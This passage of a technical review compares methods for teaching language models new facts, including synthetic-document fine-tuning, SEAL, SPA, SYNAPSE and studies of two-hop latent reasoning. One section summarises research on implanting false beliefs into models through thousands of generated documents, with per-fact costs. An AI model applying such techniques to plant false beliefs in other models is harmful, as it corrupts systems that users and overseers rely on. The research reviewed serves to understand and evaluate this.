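| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and learned implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Reinforcement learning added 7.3 points to the single-passage score and made the small model about as good a writer as GPT-4.1. Their scores differ by 0.7 points, well within the sampling error of about 3 points. With 200 passages together, the learned implications scored 4.4 points higher than GPT-4.1's.

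### What the reward teaches

A simple change of prompt does as much as the reinforcement learning. Zweiger and colleagues tried five prompts, again with one passage at a time:

| Prompt | Before reinforcement learning | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7% | 47.0% |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3% | 51.8% |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0% | 52.1% |
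| Rewrite the passage in different ways | 49.4% | 55.6% |
| Rewrite it as questions and answers | 37.3% | 48.7% |

Asking for a long list adds 9.6 points, more than both rounds of reinforcement learning add on the original prompt. Training still helps with every prompt, by 2.5 to 11.4 points.

The best prompt asks only for rewording. This is compatible with the finding that paraphrases do little for entailed facts, because the answer to every SQuAD question is a phrase from the passage, and a model can do well by remembering the passage. Text that restates facts clearly therefore earns a higher reward. Zweiger and colleagues give an example in which the lists become more detailed over training, and suggest that the model learns to break a passage into simple facts.

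A reward based on questions about consequences, like those in PropMEND's meta-training, might teach the model to write more useful implications, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Seven prompts and much more text

In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a few good prompts are enough if the model writes a lot of text. SPA uses seven prompts, one each for key concepts, a mind map, implications, demanding questions with answers, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation. It runs each prompt many times on each passage and trains on all the results.

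Tang and colleagues repeated the SQuAD test using Qwen2.5-7B both to generate the synthetic text and as the model trained on it. Every method in this table generated 120 million tokens for the 200 passages. In Active Reading, a model devises study strategies for each document and then applies them.

| Method | Accuracy | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.3% | – |
| SEAL | 74.2% | 0.71 |
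| Rephrasing | 86.9% | 0.92 |
| Questions and answers | 89.6% | 0.97 |
| Active Reading | 90.3% | 0.98 |
| SPA | 91.3% | 1.00 |
| Passage in prompt | 91.4% | 1.00 |

SPA matches the prompt to within the sampling error of about 2 points, but so do Active Reading and plain questions and answers. Even rephrasing beats SEAL by nearly 13 points. SEAL beats SPA only when there is very little text. These scores aren't comparable with those of Zweiger and colleagues, because Tang and colleagues changed the training settings and graded only the first paragraph of each answer.

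An untrained model given an implications prompt reached 85.5% with 22 million tokens. SEAL's trained writer started from the same model and used almost the same prompt, but scored 11 points lower with more than five times as much text. So the training that helps when the model writes five lists seems to hurt when it writes thousands.

Tang and colleagues blame a loss of diversity. To measure it, they compressed 105 samples per passage from each method, since repetitive text compresses more. SEAL's text shrank about 19-fold and SPA's about 4.4-fold. Training the writer only on the best list for each passage may teach it to write the same kind of list every time.

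Diversity can't be the whole explanation, though. The questions and answers compressed more than the rephrased passages, 9.0-fold against 5.1-fold, but led to a higher score. SQuAD also didn't require all seven prompts. With 22 million tokens, implications and demanding questions alone scored 88.2%, compared with 87.7% for the full set.

### Results on multi-hop questions

Tang and colleagues also tested on MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions that each draw on several news articles. GPT-4o-mini wrote 15 million tokens about the 609 articles behind the questions.

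| Training text | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 73.2% |
| Active Reading | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| EntiGraph | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| SPA | 86.6% | 88.4% |

SPA beats the next-best method by 1.2 points on one model and 3.9 on the other. Each generated text covers only one article, so the model may have had to combine information from different texts to answer a question, which would be evidence of multi-hop reasoning.

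But the untrained models already answer 61 to 73% of the questions correctly, so many answers must be guessable or already known. Some questions also give several clues to the same answer. One describes a company through its assets, its losses and its links to a related business, as reported by three news outlets, and the answer is Alameda Research. A model that remembers one of those articles well might name the company without using the other two. The recovered share can't be calculated because the experiment doesn't include a score with the articles in the prompt.

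On the documents Yang and colleagues used, SPA scored 57.0% with 455 million tokens, compared with EntiGraph's published score of 56.2%. When Tang and colleagues retrained a model using EntiGraph's data and code, it scored 54.5%. That is 1.7 points below the published score, a larger difference than SPA's 0.8-point lead, so the lead could be chance.

### Does a stronger writer help?

A stronger writer helps more when there is less text. In another test on those documents, Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 27 million tokens of questions and answers. It scored 53.0% when GPT-4 Turbo wrote them and 47.5% when the weaker gpt-oss-120b did. With 455 million tokens from gpt-oss-120b, about 17 times as many, the score rose to 52.3%. Since gpt-oss-120b costs about a fiftieth as much per token, generating this larger set would cost roughly a third as much as generating the GPT-4 Turbo set,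 although training on it would cost more.

A good prompt also makes up for a weaker writing model. With 27 million tokens written by gpt-oss-120b, SPA's prompts raised the score from 47.5% to 52.3%. Increasing the text to 455 million tokens added another 4.8 points, or about 1.2 points per doubling.

The SQuAD results show that a 7-billion-parameter model can write its own synthetic text when the task is recall, but it makes mistakes. According to one source passage, Chestnut Avenue borders a neighborhood in Fresno, California, whose main roads are Kings Canyon Avenue and Clovis Avenue. In a sample of generated text that Tang and colleagues include, those two roads become the eastern and southern borders. Yang and colleagues checked some of GPT-4 Turbo's text by hand and found no factual errors, which suggests that a stronger model is safer to use.

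Training on large amounts of synthetic text can also damage a model's other knowledge. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 62.3% to 56.0% after training on 455 million tokens of SPA's text with no general text mixed in. EntiGraph's text did about the same damage in this setup. But training Qwen on 11 million tokens about the SQuAD passages hardly changed its average score on four general tests.

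Randomly altering the training text can provide some of the benefit of extra text without a writer. *KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) replaced random input tokens during training but still trained the model to predict the original next token, so each pass used a slightly different version of each document. On documents about 24 invented companies, Mistral-7B scored 26.8% with this method, compared with 22.4% after ordinary training on nine times as much rephrased text and 24.5% on five times as much EntiGraph text. All these scores are low. Combining the altered inputs with paraphrases worked best. The questions test what the documents state, so the study doesn't show whether the method helps with entailed facts.

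### Implanting a false fact in a larger model

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use implanted facts in their reasoning. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than the models in the passage experiments. They trained a separate copy on each of 24 false facts, such as the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

The researchers first wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. A language model then planned and wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared the resulting model with the best of 20 persuasive system prompts and with AlphaEdit, which they used to write each claim from the description into the weights separately.

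There were three tests of wider effects, illustrated here with the cake example:

- In a practical task, the model might write code for a smart oven.
- In a question about consequences, it might describe safety rules for a commercial bakery. The question doesn't mention the false fact.
- In a rough estimate, it might work out a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

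Another language model judged whether each response better fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses. The document-trained and prompted models used the false facts in all three tests, though less reliably when a fact was absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. AlphaEdit mostly failed, and giving it more rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help.

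This is good evidence that a weight edit can affect fairly distant reasoning, and it is the most direct test of entailed facts among these large-scale experiments. But the starting description already included some of the fact's implications, and a document about bakery safety could easily state the consequence being tested, so the results don't separate consequences the model inferred from those stated in its training documents. Choosing between two versions of the world is also easier than naming one correct answer out of thousands.

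Slocum and colleagues varied the documents by changing the number of prompts used to generate them, while keeping the total at 40,000. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the original description. Greater variety barely changed answers to direct questions but substantially improved performance on the wider tests, an improvement that extra volume can't explain.

In the same study, which included models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in the implanted facts was at least as strong in larger models as in smaller ones. But these tests covered only the facts themselves, so they don't show whether larger models are better at working out the consequences.

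### The cost per fact

Dividing the generated text by the number of passages or facts gives a rough comparison:

| Experiment | Generated tokens | Tokens per passage or fact | What the questions test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA on MultiHop-RAG | 15 million for 609 articles | 25,000 | Information from several articles |
| SPA on SQuAD | 120 million for 200 passages | 600,000 | Recall of a passage |
| EntiGraph on articles and short books | 455 million for 265 documents | 1.7 million | Understanding of one document |
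| Slocum and colleagues | 20 million for one fact | 20 million | Belief in the fact and its consequences |

The SQuAD passages average only about 150 tokens, so SPA generated roughly 4,000 tokens for every original one. Each passage contains several facts, however, and SPA generated about 123,000 tokens per test question on SQuAD, compared with 99,000 for EntiGraph.

Much smaller amounts already help. SPA's samples average about 190 tokens, so five per passage, as in SEAL, would total under 1,000 tokens. Tang and colleagues got 58.2% on SQuAD with five samples and 70.7% with 27. Going from 110,000 to 600,000 tokens per passage added less than 4 points.

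False facts seem to need more text. Slocum and colleagues found that models usually began to accept them after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Generating the full set of 40,000 documents cost about $80 per fact with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. For the more plausible facts, repeating a smaller set worked about as well. Generating only 2,000 documents would cost about $4 with Haiku, though training would take just as long.

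An editor such as PropMEND needs much less synthetic text. Its main experiment used 4,000 short stories with questions. Even if each story and its questions took 500 tokens, the training set would total 2 million tokens, a tenth of what Slocum and colleagues generated for a single fact. After about 10 hours of meta-training, each edit takes about two seconds and needs only the text of the new fact. Implanting 1,000 facts with 40,000 documents each would require 20 billion tokens, which would cost $80,000 to generate at the Haiku price.

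SEAL's two rounds of reinforcement learning took about 12 hours on two H100 GPUs, and every new passage still requires generating text and fine-tuning on it.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trains a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact, with the fact stated in the system prompt, so that the model learns to believe facts it finds there. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the model gave up its beliefs more easily under repeated challenge than one trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

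PropMEND takes little compute per edit, but it can't fully replace generated documents because it works much less well on unfamiliar entities and relations. It makes most sense for many simple edits involving familiar ones. For a few important facts that a model has to use in longer reasoning, the evidence favors a large and varied set of documents.

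## Does implication training reach relations it left out?

Generated text can't state every consequence of a new fact, so it matters whether training on some consequences helps a model with others. The most direct attempt to test this with generated text uses a method called SYNAPSE, which scores about 10 points higher than putting the facts in the prompt. Nearly all of that lead comes from open-ended questions about the effects of events, and on multi-hop questions SYNAPSE does no better than the prompt. The evaluation also doesn't cleanly separate the relations used in training from those tested.

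### Fictional events from 2030 to 2035

*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduced SYNAPSE and a benchmark, ParallelEvents, which describes 41 invented future events, including natural disasters, a British general election and the 2034 World Cup. Language models drafted each event as a knowledge graph modelled on Wikidata, and people checked the drafts and corrected about 35% of the entities.

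Edits about future events avoid two problems with other benchmarks. Real changes soon enter the training text of newer models, and counterfactual edits contradict much of what a model has learned. In 38% of MQuAKE's counterfactual edits, the subject and the old object appear together in at least 1,000 Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.4% of edits in ParallelEvents. But because so many of the entities in ParallelEvents are new, it mostly tests adding facts, which is easier than replacing them.

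There are three types of question:

- Single-hop questions ask for one inserted fact, such as the wind speed of the fictional Typhoon Kael.
- Multi-hop questions chain about three facts on average. By definition, all of them come from the event graphs, so a question may combine several new facts instead of a new fact and a stored one.
- Causal questions ask about effects that the graphs don't contain, such as what a disaster did to the local economy. An answer is correct if it identifies a relevant event and the right trend.

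The causal questions come closest to testing consequences left out of training, but many of the trends are easy to guess. For example, a model that knows a typhoon hit a region can probably work out what happened to tourism there.

### How SYNAPSE trains a model

SYNAPSE has three stages:

1. GPT-4.1 writes news articles about each event, and the model trains on them as ordinary text. For 542 facts, there were 210 articles with about 235,000 words.
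2. GPT-4.1 writes questions, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Preferred answers to multi-hop and causal questions reason step by step. Rejected answers give an outdated fact, invent one, or claim not to know. In 40% of the pairs, the question has no known answer, and the preferred response is to decline.
3. The model trains on general preference data to limit damage to its other abilities.

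The second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one answer over another:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here y<sub>w</sub> is the preferred answer to question x, y<sub>l</sub> is the rejected one, and p<sub>ref</sub> is the model before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers the rejected answer's by 15, the expression in brackets becomes 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the loss falls to 0.13.

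The loss can also fall if both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops further. Zheng and colleagues therefore add a small term that directly rewards the preferred answer.

The generated text for 542 facts totals 3.7 million tokens, or about 6,900 per fact. Slocum and colleagues used 20 million for one.

### Results with 542 facts

SYNAPSE scored 73.7% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The in-context methods averaged 63.3%, and the best of them, IKE, reached 64.2%.

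| Method on Llama 3.1 8B | All questions | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 9.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% | 12.9% |
| IKE, 32 facts in prompt | 64.2% | 95.5% | 44.0% | 41.4% |
| IKE, all 542 facts in prompt | 62.4% | 92.9% | 53.5% | 29.3% |
| SYNAPSE | 73.7% | 87.5% | 44.2% | 84.3% |
| SYNAPSE, 10 facts in prompt | 79.8% | 98.5% | 54.8% | 76.9% |

Of the 389 multi-hop questions, SYNAPSE answered 172 correctly and IKE answered 171. With all the facts in its prompt, IKE answered 208 correctly. SYNAPSE's recovered share against that prompt is 0.83, assuming the unedited model could answer none of the 389 questions. This is a good result for a weight edit, but it isn't an improvement on prompting.

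SYNAPSE's lead comes from the causal questions, where it answered 328 correctly and IKE answered 161. Some of this difference arises because the in-context methods declined 44% of the causal questions, while SYNAPSE's training penalizes needless refusals. A fairer baseline would include an instruction to treat the listed events as real and always give a best guess.

SYNAPSE does worse than IKE on single-hop questions because it often gets exact numbers wrong. About 64% of the questions that IKE got right and SYNAPSE got wrong involved numbers, such as wind speeds or attendance figures. Putting ten retrieved facts in the prompt fixes most of these errors but lowers the causal score.

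Accuracy falls as the number of inserted facts grows, from 85.6% with 150 facts to 73.7% with 542 and 72.5% with 1,536. The last drop looks small partly because the largest test has a higher share of causal questions, which SYNAPSE answers more accurately than other questions. By the researchers' counts, causal questions make up 30% of the 542-fact test and 43% of the 1,536-fact test. Accuracy on causal questions alone fell from 84.3% to 79.7%. The larger sets also add new kinds of event, so the number of facts isn't the only difference.

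### The weak fine-tuning baselines

LoRA and single-layer fine-tuning scored only about 12%. Zheng and colleagues state that these baselines used the same synthetic text and questions as SYNAPSE, and conclude that SYNAPSE's gain comes from its method rather than the data.

However, the baselines were probably undertrained. Their learning rate was 0.00001, a tenth of what Shi used for LoRA adapters. In a separate check on questions from the training data, a fine-tuned baseline raised the probability of the right answer on only 26% of questions, compared with 94% for SYNAPSE. If the baselines didn't learn their training answers, their results can't show whether learning them would have helped.

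A test with 150 facts gives a better comparison:

| Training on 150 facts | All questions | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 65.2% | 81.6% | 24.8% | 81.0% |
| Articles only | 70.5% | 80.3% | 42.6% | 84.0% |
| Preference pairs only | 70.5% | 87.5% | 30.7% | 85.0% |
| Articles and preference pairs | 82.2% | 91.4% | 54.5% | 96.0% |
| Full SYNAPSE | 85.6% | 95.4% | 61.4% | 95.0% |
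| IKE, no training | 73.9% | 96.0% | 61.4% | 53.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers reaches 65.2%, so this kind of data can work without preference training. The smaller number of facts makes the task easier but probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 65% and 12%. Combining articles with preference pairs helps most on multi-hop questions, though full SYNAPSE still only ties with IKE on them.

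### What SYNAPSE holds out

Zheng and colleagues say their training questions use relations that are absent from the test. This can't be true of the single-hop facts, because a model can't know the wind speed of an invented typhoon unless its training data includes it. The single-hop questions therefore test recall.

For a multi-hop training question with relations r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>k</sub>, their formula requires only that

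$$\exists j \in \{1, \dots, k\} \ \text{such that} \ r_j \notin R_{\text{eval}}$$

where R<sub>eval</sub> is the set of relations in the test. One new relation anywhere in the chain is enough. Suppose a test question asks for the population of the country where a typhoon struck. Training could include one question about that country's highest mountain and another about the population of a footballer's birthplace, provided that "highest mountain" and "birthplace" aren't in the test. The model would then have practised both tested relations, though never together.

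In an appendix, they describe a stricter rule that requires the final relation of each training chain to be new. This rule would exclude the question about the birthplace's population. The earlier relations could still be familiar, as they are in PropMEND's test.

Neither rule covers the news articles. The instructions for writing them call for plausible future implications, so an article about a flood might mention the fall in tourism that a causal question is about. The researchers found that only 1.79% of the generated questions overlap with test questions, but this check doesn't include the articles.

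The model trained only on preference pairs avoids this problem because it never saw the articles. It scored 85.0% on causal questions about types of consequence that were meant to be absent from training. This is the study's best evidence that training on some effects of an event helps with others. However, the excluded effects may closely resemble the trained ones, and many may be guessable from the event alone.

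The same model scored 30.7% on multi-hop questions, half of IKE's 61.4%. Liu and colleagues also found that PropMEND recovers about half of the prompt's gain on new relations, but the tests are so different that the agreement may be a coincidence. Unlike PropMEND's test, SYNAPSE's has no matching score for familiar relations, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy drops on new ones. K-Edit's test has a different weakness, because it removed individual triples rather than whole relation types.

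### How much comes from reasoning in writing?

SYNAPSE's preferred answers name each intermediate entity in order. A model that learns to answer this way can break a three-hop question into three single-hop ones. Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that written reasoning can help a model use an edit that it otherwise can't.

Zheng and colleagues also tried context distillation using only the final answers. Averaged over three models, it scored 13.5% on multi-hop questions, compared with 43.0% for SYNAPSE. Written reasoning probably explains much, but not all, of this gap. On Llama, the distilled model also scored 22 points lower on single-hop questions, so it had learned the facts less well.

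*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* separates the two effects better. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on questions that ask either for the new fact (single-hop) or for something that follows from it (multi-hop). The training targets were either answers alone or reasoning followed by an answer. They tested the models on MQuAKE's multi-hop questions, with and without written reasoning.

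| Training questions | Training targets | Tested without reasoning | Tested with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | Answers | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| Multi-hop | Answers | 89.0% | 43.6% |
| Single-hop | Reasoning and answers | – | 60.8% |
| Multi-hop | Reasoning and answers | – | 83.0% |

Training on multi-hop questions raises accuracy from 36.0% to 89.0% even when neither the training targets nor the test answers include written reasoning. Implication training can therefore change a model's immediate answers as well as teach it to reason in steps.

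The score falls to 43.6% when the same model reasons in writing. Many MQuAKE edits are implausible, and reasoning can expose their conflict with what the model learned earlier. In one case, the model stated an edited marriage, called it fictional and went back to the old fact. On more realistic updates about invented people, reasoning raised accuracy from 71.9% to 99.0% on questions that combine two or three new facts.

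This experiment didn't hold out relations. For an edit that makes Martin Luther King Jr. a citizen of Vietnam, the training questions cover the capital and official language of his country, and questions in MQuAKE often cover similar facts. Another test used unseen question templates, which change the wording but not the relation.

The prompt specified 30 to 40 such questions per edit, enough to cover many of the likely test answers. Shi's smaller models, trained on about five per edit, scored far lower. The scoring also differed, but covering more of the answers could explain part of the gap.

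### 100 edits from MQuAKE-Remastered

Zheng and colleagues also tested SYNAPSE on MQuAKE-Remastered, a corrected version of MQuAKE. They made 100 counterfactual edits to the Llama model and measured accuracy on the questions used in training, on unseen questions whose answers should change, and on questions whose answers should stay the same.

| Training data | Trained questions | Unseen consequences | Unedited facts |
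|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 2.0% | 54.1% |
| Edited facts | 73.1% | 76.0% | 10.0% |
| Edited and unedited facts | 85.0% | 77.0% | 52.1% |

The table lists 77.0% for unseen consequences, but the paper's text gives 75.0%. Both figures are far above the 33.3% for GWalk, a method that retrieves edited facts from a graph and puts them in the prompt.

Training on edited facts alone almost eliminated the model's accuracy on unedited ones. The model probably gave the new answers to many questions the edits didn't affect, which would also inflate its score on consequences. Adding examples of unedited facts restored most of the lost accuracy without lowering the consequence score, so giving the new answers indiscriminately can't explain all of the 77%.

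But this experiment doesn't test new relations either. The training set consists of MQuAKE questions about the same edits, and the relations in those questions can also appear in the test questions. The experiment shows that the model can answer new questions about edits it was trained to use.

### Practice in fictional worlds

Training can teach a model to combine facts in a way that carries over to very different relations, at least when the facts are in the prompt. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on problems generated by simple rules. In one dataset, each world has 25 invented people, and the model might have to name the nephew of a friend of someone who likes birdwatching. Other datasets contain logic puzzles or arithmetic problems. The main reward depends only on the final answer.

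Training on the invented people raised a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's scores on five multi-hop benchmarks by 56 to 131% in relative terms. Even training on arithmetic problems, which contain no relations such as "spouse" or "birthplace", raised this model's F1 score on HotpotQA from 35.7 to 47.9, and that of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 59.4 to 66.6.

Some of the improvement comes from learning the answer format. Rewarding only the correct format raised the larger model's score to about 64, most of the way to 66.6. The smaller model gained only about 2 points this way, so its improvement is better evidence of a reasoning skill. Fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same arithmetic problems helped much less, with scores of 40.0 and 57.6.

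Kabra and colleagues supplied every necessary fact in the prompt during both training and testing. The result therefore shows that skill at combining facts from the prompt can transfer, but not that the model can combine facts an edit has written into its weights.

The same limit applies to CoT2Edit, a method from *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026). It trains models of 8 to 14 billion parameters to reason from edited facts, and they do well on several editing benchmarks that weren't used in training. But at test time a retriever finds the relevant edit and adds it to the prompt.

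Facts stored in a model's weights may need a different kind of practice, in which each fact serves as the second step of a two-hop question. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented symbolic facts. The model learned every fact individually, but only some facts also appeared in two-hop training questions. It eventually answered new two-hop questions when the second fact had already served as a second step in training, but accuracy stayed near chance when that fact had appeared only on its own. The study held out facts, not relation types, so practice with a relation wasn't enough to make every fact that used it available as a second step.

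The question about the British prime minister's spouse resembles the easier case, because the new fact comes first and the second fact is an old one. Yet ordinary fine-tuning usually fails on such questions in pretrained models. Shi's method does much better without training on any multi-hop questions, so it needs no examples of a second relation. On a 14-billion-parameter model, it answers 78% of the non-verbatim questions. A model may therefore be able to combine an edit with relations left out of training without first being trained on other consequences.

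## Why do untrained consequences often fail to follow?

When an edited model answers a multi-hop question without written reasoning, it has to combine the facts in a single pass through its layers. This can fail because the edit is in the wrong layers, because the model learned the new fact in a form it can't connect to other facts, or because it has had too little practice combining facts. Each explanation has some experimental support. Lack of practice best predicts the weak results on new relations, but the evidence for this is indirect.

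### The order of layers

A model has to identify Burnham before it can look up his wife, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If the model stores the marriage in layer 10 but doesn't identify Burnham until layer 20, it has already passed the layer it needs. Researchers call this failure "hopping too late".

Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, looked for this failure in unedited models. They chose two-hop questions where the model could recall both facts, and took the vector that each layer computes at the question's last token. They then copied the vector into another prompt that makes the model generate a description of what the vector represents. If the description names the intermediate entity, the first hop's result has reached the position where the model produces its answer.

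In the 32-layer Llama-3-8B, the intermediate entity appeared there in 68% of the questions the model answered correctly, first at about layer 13 on average. For questions whose second step the model never completed from any starting point, it appeared in only 18%, first at about layer 21. The model depends on this entity. When Yao and colleagues swapped it for another, such as China for France in a question about a country's currency, the answer changed to match in 85% of cases.

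Lateness isn't the only problem. Llama also failed some questions whose second step it could make from a different starting point. In 60% of these, the intermediate entity appeared at about layer 10, which should be early enough. Yao and colleagues suspect that its signal was too weak, and they corrected many of the answers by copying the vector back into an earlier layer.

### Writing an edit into several layers

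If order matters, this is a problem for knowledge editing, because when an edit is made, there is no way to tell whether a later question will use the new fact as its first step or its second. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tried writing each ROME edit into several layers of GPT-J at once. They tested this on 599 two-hop questions from MQuAKE, where the edit changes the first fact in 240 questions and the second in 359.

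| Edited layers | First fact edited | Second fact edited | Average | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 16.1% | 76.3% | 621 |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 65.6% | 543 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9% | 12.5% | 20.2% | 50.8% | 462 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 31.6% | 17.0% | 290 |

The last two columns come from 100 CounterFact edits. Specificity covers facts about similar subjects, and fluency reflects word variety.

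The first two rows support the layer explanation. Edits to the first fact work better in an early layer, and edits to the second in a late one. The raw scores understate the second effect, because the model often can't recall a late edit when the question is reworded. ROME finds a fact through the subject's key, and the average similarity between the keys for two wordings falls from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. When the second fact was edited at layer 20, the model answered only 28% of reworded questions about it, compared with 80% for edits at layer 5. Dividing the two-hop scores by these figures to adjust for failed recall gives 36% for layer 20 and 5% for layer 5.

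Editing six layers raises the average score by 15.5 points, a 96% relative gain. But all of the gain comes from questions where the edit changes the second fact, so the answer is the new object itself. On non-verbatim questions, where the edit changes the first fact, accuracy falls by 5 points.

The damage to specificity suggests that much of the gain comes from copying. He et al. also found that when the edit changes the first fact, the new object often replaces the correct final answer. After an edit to layer 5, this happened on 30% of the questions the model could otherwise answer, compared with 56% after edits to six layers and 3% for the unedited model.

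Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) ran a cleaner test in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B on 20 new facts at once, each about a different fictional person. In one set, the facts have the form "John Doe lives in Tokyo", and the question is what language people in John Doe's city speak. In the other, they have the form "John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo", and the question is who is the mayor of the city that contains the Sensō-ji temple. The score is the average number of wrong answers, among 20 options, that the model ranks above the right one. A score of 0 is perfect, and guessing gives 9.5. Every option is the right answer to one of the questions, so a general preference for new objects can't improve the score.

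| Frozen layers | New fact comes first | New fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |

The model recalled the new facts perfectly in all six cases, but the consequences it could work out depended on which layers had learned those facts. This is strong evidence that location matters, and it fits PropMEND's better results when the edits include lower layers. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* likewise found that models retrieve fine-tuned facts in two places, at the tokens that name the entity and at the final token before the answer.

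### Combining two fine-tuned facts

Location can't explain every failure. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models on 693 invented pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", a fictional city. The two facts always appeared in separate training examples, each in 30 wordings. The models also trained on the two-hop question for 450 of the pairs, such as where Russ's spouse was born, and were tested on the other 243.

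Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, all four scored no better than chance. The two open models didn't give the right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen answer.

Balesni and colleagues then trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, so that the model would reach them in the right order. Accuracy stayed near chance. They point out that if order were the only obstacle, the model should have answered about half the questions without this step, since facts stored at random layers would be in the right order half the time. An extra loss that rewarded the model for representing the intermediate person in its middle layers didn't help on new chains either.

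The result changed when the second fact came from pretraining. Balesni and colleagues built 17 datasets, each linking about 20 fictional people to real entities. One dataset gives each person a favorite programming language, and the questions ask about that language's creator or release year. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B only on the new facts and tested it on 63 types of question:

| Question | Accuracy |
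|---|---|
| New fact | Over 99% |
| Fact from pretraining | About 65% |
| Both combined, without written reasoning | About 20% |

Dividing 20 by 65 suggests that the model combined the facts in roughly three out of ten cases where it knew the second one. That rate isn't high, but a model can't get these answers by copying or by remembering them from pretraining.

The question about the prime minister's spouse is as hard as the one about Russ only if the model also has to learn about Burnham's marriage through separate fine-tuning. MQuAKE questions that depend on two edits are harder for the same reason.

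Putting both new facts in the same training document also raised Llama's accuracy above chance. The benefit shrank as more text separated the two facts, and accuracy fell back to chance when facts about ten other chains came between them. This may be one reason long generated documents work better than isolated statements. However, a model trained on both facts together may simply learn to associate Russ with Showing.

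Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem lies with the intermediate entity. When the model learns about the marriage, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To find the birthplace, it needs Hay as an input, and the two internal representations may not match. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) measured how many two-hop answers transformers of different sizes could learn. Their results suggest a related explanation, that a model has to learn each fact twice to use it in either step. With written reasoning, learning each fact once seems to be enough. But their probes didn't find the duplicate facts inside the models.

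### How pretraining can prepare a model for new facts

Feng and colleagues theorize that a model can acquire the ability to use new facts when pretraining presents a fact before its consequence. Suppose a model has already stored the fact that someone lives in Tokyo when it is trained on the statement that people in that person's city speak Japanese. It can memorize the statement, or it can learn a general step from a stored city to its language, which will also work for people it learns about later. If the consequence comes first, the model can only memorize it.

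They tested this with a consequence that no model could have seen before. They paired 20 cities with animals, such as Tokyo with the tiger, and invented two relations so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo-7B on both kinds of statement for 80 people, then on only the "dax" statements for 20 new people, and asked it for the new people's animals.

The model did much better on the new people if it had learned the facts before their consequences, or the two mixed together, than if it had learned the consequences first. It had learned all the training statements in every case, so the difference must come from how it learned them.

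In a second test, Feng and colleagues recorded how the weights changed while the model learned the consequences. They then added that change to a copy of the model that had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the animals implied by the different cities improved from 9.1 to 1.1. As a control, they added the weight change from a model that had learned the consequences without the facts, and the average rank was 8.4. The original weight change therefore contained a reusable step from city to animal. It also contained some memorized answers, since the rank of the original animals improved from 8.6 to 3.3.

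These tests all used the same 20 cities, and the effects were weaker in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2-7B. The effects also depended heavily on the learning rate. OLMo learned the new facts equally well at 0.000003 and 0.00001, but did much worse on their consequences at the higher rate. High learning rates may also explain some of the poor results for fine-tuning in other studies.

### The ratio of inferred to basic facts

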